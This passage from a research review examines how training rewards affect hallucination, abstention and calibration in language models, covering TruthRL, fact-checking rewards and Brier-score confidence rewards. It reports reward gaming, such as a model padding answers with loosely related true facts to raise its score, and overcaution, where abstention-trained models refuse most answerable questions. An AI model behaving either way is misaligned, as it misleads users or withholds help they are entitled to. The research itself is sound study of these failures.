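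Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself. This supports the use of fact-checking rewards, which other researchers have tried.

A biased reward model doesn't always produce a biased assistant, though. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama 3.2 model with Skywork-V2-8B, the same reward model that rewarded invented details about fictitious events. After 600 steps of ordinary training, the Llama model's stated confidence and its accuracy on TriviaQA were about the same as before. It may have already picked up some of these habits in earlier post-training, and the training prompts covered general requests rather than fictitious events. Even so, the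 result suggests that auditing a reward model isn't enough to predict how an assistant trained with it will behave.

### Fixing one bias can feed another

Long answers are the best-known side effect of preference training, and many developers try to correct for them. Lamparth and colleagues did so by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

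They trained the Llama model with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, four times for each value.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter, as intended. But the model also became more confident, its confidence became a less reliable guide to whether it was right, and it answered far fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU scores would have thought the correction had worked.

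Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another and with quality, so when one stops raising the reward, the model may rely more on another. A length penalty discourages hedging. With λ at 8, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points, and the reward model may already score hedged answers lower. But the experiment doesn't establish that greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could hurt accuracy more on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones.

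Correcting a reward model's bias can also create the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues compared reward models on correct solutions to school mathematics problems, in a concise version of about 171 words and a wordy one of about 477. An older reward model favoured the wordy solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, were instead more likely to choose a short wrong solution over a long correct one.

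Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but the assistant will later write answers that aren't in the collection. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from the fixed collection can reliably distinguish a real fix from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases in which the reward model, correction and test results are the same and only the starting language model differs. The outcomes range from success to harm.

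Researchers can distinguish these outcomes by training a model with the corrected reward and measuring its new answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, although optimization pressure could still move to a feature that nobody is measuring. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that the trained model had improved overall, but none of the 30 measured how confident its answers had become.

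## Training with rewards that check facts or pay for admitting ignorance

Researchers have tested the incentive explanation by changing how models are rewarded in training. Some researchers give models credit for admitting ignorance, some check the models' claims against web pages, and some score the models' stated confidence.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Right-or-wrong grading favours guessing, like an exam that gives no marks for a blank. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. A model that admits when it is unsure will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

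Their remedy is to state a *confidence target*, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only if p is greater than t, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the target. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with a 0.6 chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. With t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 and the same guess scores 0.2 on average. With t = 0, wrong answers lose no points, as in ordinary grading.

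Kalai and colleagues want the target stated in the instructions because no single level of caution suits every penalty. A model given the target can adjust its caution to match. They also want developers to add targets to established benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, instead of creating more hallucination tests. A model that does well on a hallucination test would still lose points for being cautious on all the other benchmarks.

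This argument describes an ideal test-taker. It doesn't show that real models guess because of how developers grade them, which takes a training experiment.

### Changing the value of "I don't know"

Rewarding only correct answers can remove much of a model's existing tendency to abstain. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, report that standard reinforcement learning could reduce refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, the models regained much of their tendency to refuse and lost little accuracy on solvable problems. However, the unanswerable questions were mathematics problems with missing or ambiguous information, so the models had to detect a gap in the question rather than in their own knowledge.

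Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, ran a closer test with factual questions. They compared a binary and a ternary reward, both of which gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The binary reward also gave −1 for abstentions such as "I don't know", while the ternary reward gave them 0.

They used a training method called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. The *advantage* of answer i is

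$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

where r_i is its reward. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. Under the binary reward both score −1, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. Under the ternary reward, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. In larger groups, the ternary reward strengthens abstaining if wrong answers outnumber right ones and weakens it if right ones outnumber wrong ones. This amounts to a confidence target of 0.5.

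The researchers trained two models on questions from the CRAG benchmark and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives the average results when the models had no documents to consult.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Imitation of right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| | Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
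| | Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Imitation of right answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| | Binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Changing the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 cut wrong answers by about two-thirds in Llama and four-fifths in Qwen. This is strong evidence that rewards affect how often a model guesses. But both models also gave fewer right answers than with the binary reward.

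Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with three different rewards for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, an answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average. An abstention reward of 2t − 1 therefore sets the confidence target at t, because answering scores better than abstaining only when p is above t. The results below are from tests on CRAG in which the model had documents to consult.

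| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent target | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

When the reward for abstaining was higher, the model abstained more and made fewer errors, as the incentive explanation predicts. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of zero, but this preference depends on their main score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives no credit for abstentions. If each abstention were worth half a point, the reward of 0.5 would score slightly higher. In *TIAR* (2026), Wu and colleagues let the user set the abstention reward by choosing a risk level t, which makes the reward 2t − 1.

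### Checking the claims in a long answer

A biography makes many claims, so a single grade of right or wrong gives the model little information about which ones to change. In early work on factuality tuning, Tian and colleagues (2023) and FLAME (2024) used automatic fact-checkers to build pairs of more and less accurate answers, then trained models to prefer the more accurate ones. Because they fixed the pairs before training, the pairs could not cover new kinds of error that appeared during it.

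Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, instead checked the model's new answers throughout training. Their system works as follows:

1. The model writes four answers to a question.
2. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, splits each answer into separate claims, such as "Oldquist was born in Norwich" and "Oldquist studied chemistry".
3. A program searches Google for evidence about each claim.
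4. The larger model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. A formula converts the number of supported claims into a reward.

The basic reward is F/(T + 1), where T is the number of claims in an answer and F is the number that have support. An answer with eight supported claims out of ten gets 0.73. The extra 1 in the denominator limits an answer with a single claim to 0.5, even if that claim is supported.

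A model can still raise this reward without giving a better answer. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers therefore tested a reward with two more terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

The second term rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B on six sets of questions. The last column shows how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the new model's answer to the original's.

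| What the reward paid for | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Support and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
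| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding support and detail gave the best factual accuracy but the least popular answers, because the model padded them with true general statements barely related to the question. Adding the quality comparison largely solved this problem, unless the weight on detail was too high.

With the reward for support and quality, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half still lacked support. No people checked these results, and the training and final evaluation used similar automatic methods, though with different models.

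### Failing an answer for a single error

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. A verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The researchers compared this reward with two others on Qwen3 8B. AlpacaEval in the table tests general answer quality, with a language model as judge.

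| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, rated by a language model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims with support | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The reward for overall quality slightly increased false claims in long answers, while both factual rewards reduced them substantially. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The increase in false claims was small compared with Qwen3's starting rate of 61.9%, but Qwen3 had already been through post-training, so the comparison can't show how many of its original errors came from earlier rewards.

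On PopQA, the no-contradiction reward cut wrong answers from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions. When the researchers made the models answer every question, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. The model therefore learned to invent fewer answers without gaining or losing much knowledge. This result would best support the incentive explanation.

It also supports the read-out explanation, because the model must have had some sign of which questions it was likely to get wrong. After training, the model used that sign more, but about 60% of the answers it chose to give on PopQA were still wrong.

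In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly removed false details.

A model can also avoid contradictions by saying almost nothing. To discourage this, training penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour (a *KL penalty*). In one test, the model gave short, uninformative answers when the penalty was weak, but tripling it prevented this. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another approach, which adds a preference reward to maintain quality and a length penalty to discourage padding. But Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made one model more confident and less accurate.

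The no-contradiction reward is especially weak on obscure subjects. If no retrieved page mentions Oldquist's birthplace, "Norwich" gets the same reward as "Kettering" or "I don't know". The researchers also excluded training questions for which they found fewer than three web pages, which would probably have ruled out people as obscure as Oldquist. A reward that requires support would penalize "Norwich", but it would also penalize a true birthplace that the search failed to find.

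### When models learn to refuse too much

Training a model to admit ignorance can make it decline questions it could answer. As a comparison for their ternary reward, Wei and colleagues used R-Tuning to train a Llama model to answer "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong in all 256 attempts. The model then declined 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the share it got right fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with the ternary reward declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

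The ternary reward could also make models too cautious. In tests without documents, Qwen's accuracy on the multi-step questions in MuSiQue fell from 7.9% to 3.6%, and it declined about 91% of the questions. *KARL* (2026) describes excessive refusal and lost accuracy as common problems with methods that explicitly reward abstention.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how an error penalty can make a model stop answering almost entirely. If a model answers nearly every question and loses points on average, training makes it less likely to answer. This includes easy questions, because the same weights affect many questions.

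Let a be the probability of answering a question and v the internal score that determines it, with higher values of v making an answer more likely. The training pressure on v is

$$a(1-a)\,\big[m - \beta(v-v_0)\big]$$

Here m is the average score for answering, v₀ is the original value of v, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. So once answers become rare, both the reward for answering an easy question and the pull towards the original behaviour almost disappear. The average reward rises from negative towards zero during this collapse, so a developer who watches only the reward will see an improvement.

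Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. On a group of easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, it kept answering the easy ones. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering also collapsed, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps. Each model's first token determined whether it answered, so the experiment doesn't cover refusals in free-form text.

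GRPO can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty, because it divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose a group contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, a penalty designed for a confidence target of 0.9 works like one designed for 0.5. A model trained this way with Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule might therefore not become as cautious as the rule requires.

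*TruthRL* used a penalty of 1, which this rescaling leaves unchanged. Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions may also have been easy enough that answering increased the reward on average. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a different safeguard, a higher reward for refusing questions the model is less likely to get right. This reward falls, and can become negative, when the model refuses too often across a batch.

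### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another way to prevent this collapse is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. Software can then withhold answers below whatever confidence level the user chooses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the reward

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. Suppose "Norwich" has a 0.3 chance of being right. Stating a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while stating 0.9 loses 0.27. If the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

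Some reward formulas can favor deliberate errors over honest answers. If the reward were the Brier term alone, an honest answer with a 0.3 chance of being right would lose 0.21 on average, while an obviously wrong answer given with zero confidence would lose nothing. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic score causes the same problem, even with the point for correctness, because the honest answer would lose 0.31 on average and the deliberate error would still lose nothing.

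Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on a modified version of HotpotQA, in which each question comes with paragraphs that sometimes lack the information needed to answer it. The *calibration error* in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
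|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinary reward-trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so prompting doesn't explain most of the improvement. On other tests, the average gap was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. A model trained this way can also still write "Norwich", but it attaches a warning that a reader or another program has to use.

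Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward with more weight on correctness. With equal weights, the average reward of p² is almost flat near zero, so small gains in accuracy barely raise the reward for a model that is nearly always wrong. In their single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, confidence was high enough to answer 98% of questions, and accuracy was 94%. They read the confidence from the model's activations with a linear probe, so they did not test whether the model could state it in words.

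### Teaching a base model rare facts

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried to increase what base models know rather than how often they abstain. They argue that common answers crowd out rare ones, so a model might give London as the birthplace of many obscure people. When they asked one model what Yungay is the capital of, the right answer ranked 29th among the model's candidate answers.

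Their method first collects a model's most common wrong answers to each type of question. It then combines ordinary training to predict the right answer with direct preference optimization, which makes the right answer more likely relative to the wrong ones. For Oldquist, it might make "Kettering" more likely and "London" less likely.

On PopQA, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen3 4B from 13.1% to 37.7%. Ordinary training on the same facts raised it to 30.0%, and preference training alone lowered it to 9.7%. Combining the two seems to help, which gives some support to the idea that frequent answers interfere with rare ones. But the researchers trained the model on about 13,000 PopQA questions and then tested it on PopQA, so the scores show how well it learned facts it had been taught, not whether it became less likely to invent others. The model's score on one set of reasoning problems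 also fell from 71.8% to 66.1%.

This experiment is more relevant to the learning explanation than to incentives, even though it used preference training. It changed which facts the model could produce, whereas *TruthRL* mainly changed what the model did when unsure.

### Results reported by OpenAI

According to The Verge (2026), GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in OpenAI's internal tests on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine and law. In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, inaccurate claims fell by 37.3%. It is unclear from these figures alone whether different rewards, greater knowledge or better use of web search caused the improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* lists several methods that OpenAI uses together, including human feedback, retrieval and fact-checking systems.

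An earlier comparison separates knowledge from guessing more clearly. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Incentives Drive AI Hallucinations, Calls for Scoreboard Overhaul* gives OpenAI's figures for one test. GPT-5 abstained on 52% of questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. GPT-5 therefore got 22% right and o4-mini got 24% right, so greater knowledge can't explain GPT-5's fewer errors. The pattern resembles the effect of the ternary reward in *TruthRL*, although the two OpenAI models may differ in many other ways.
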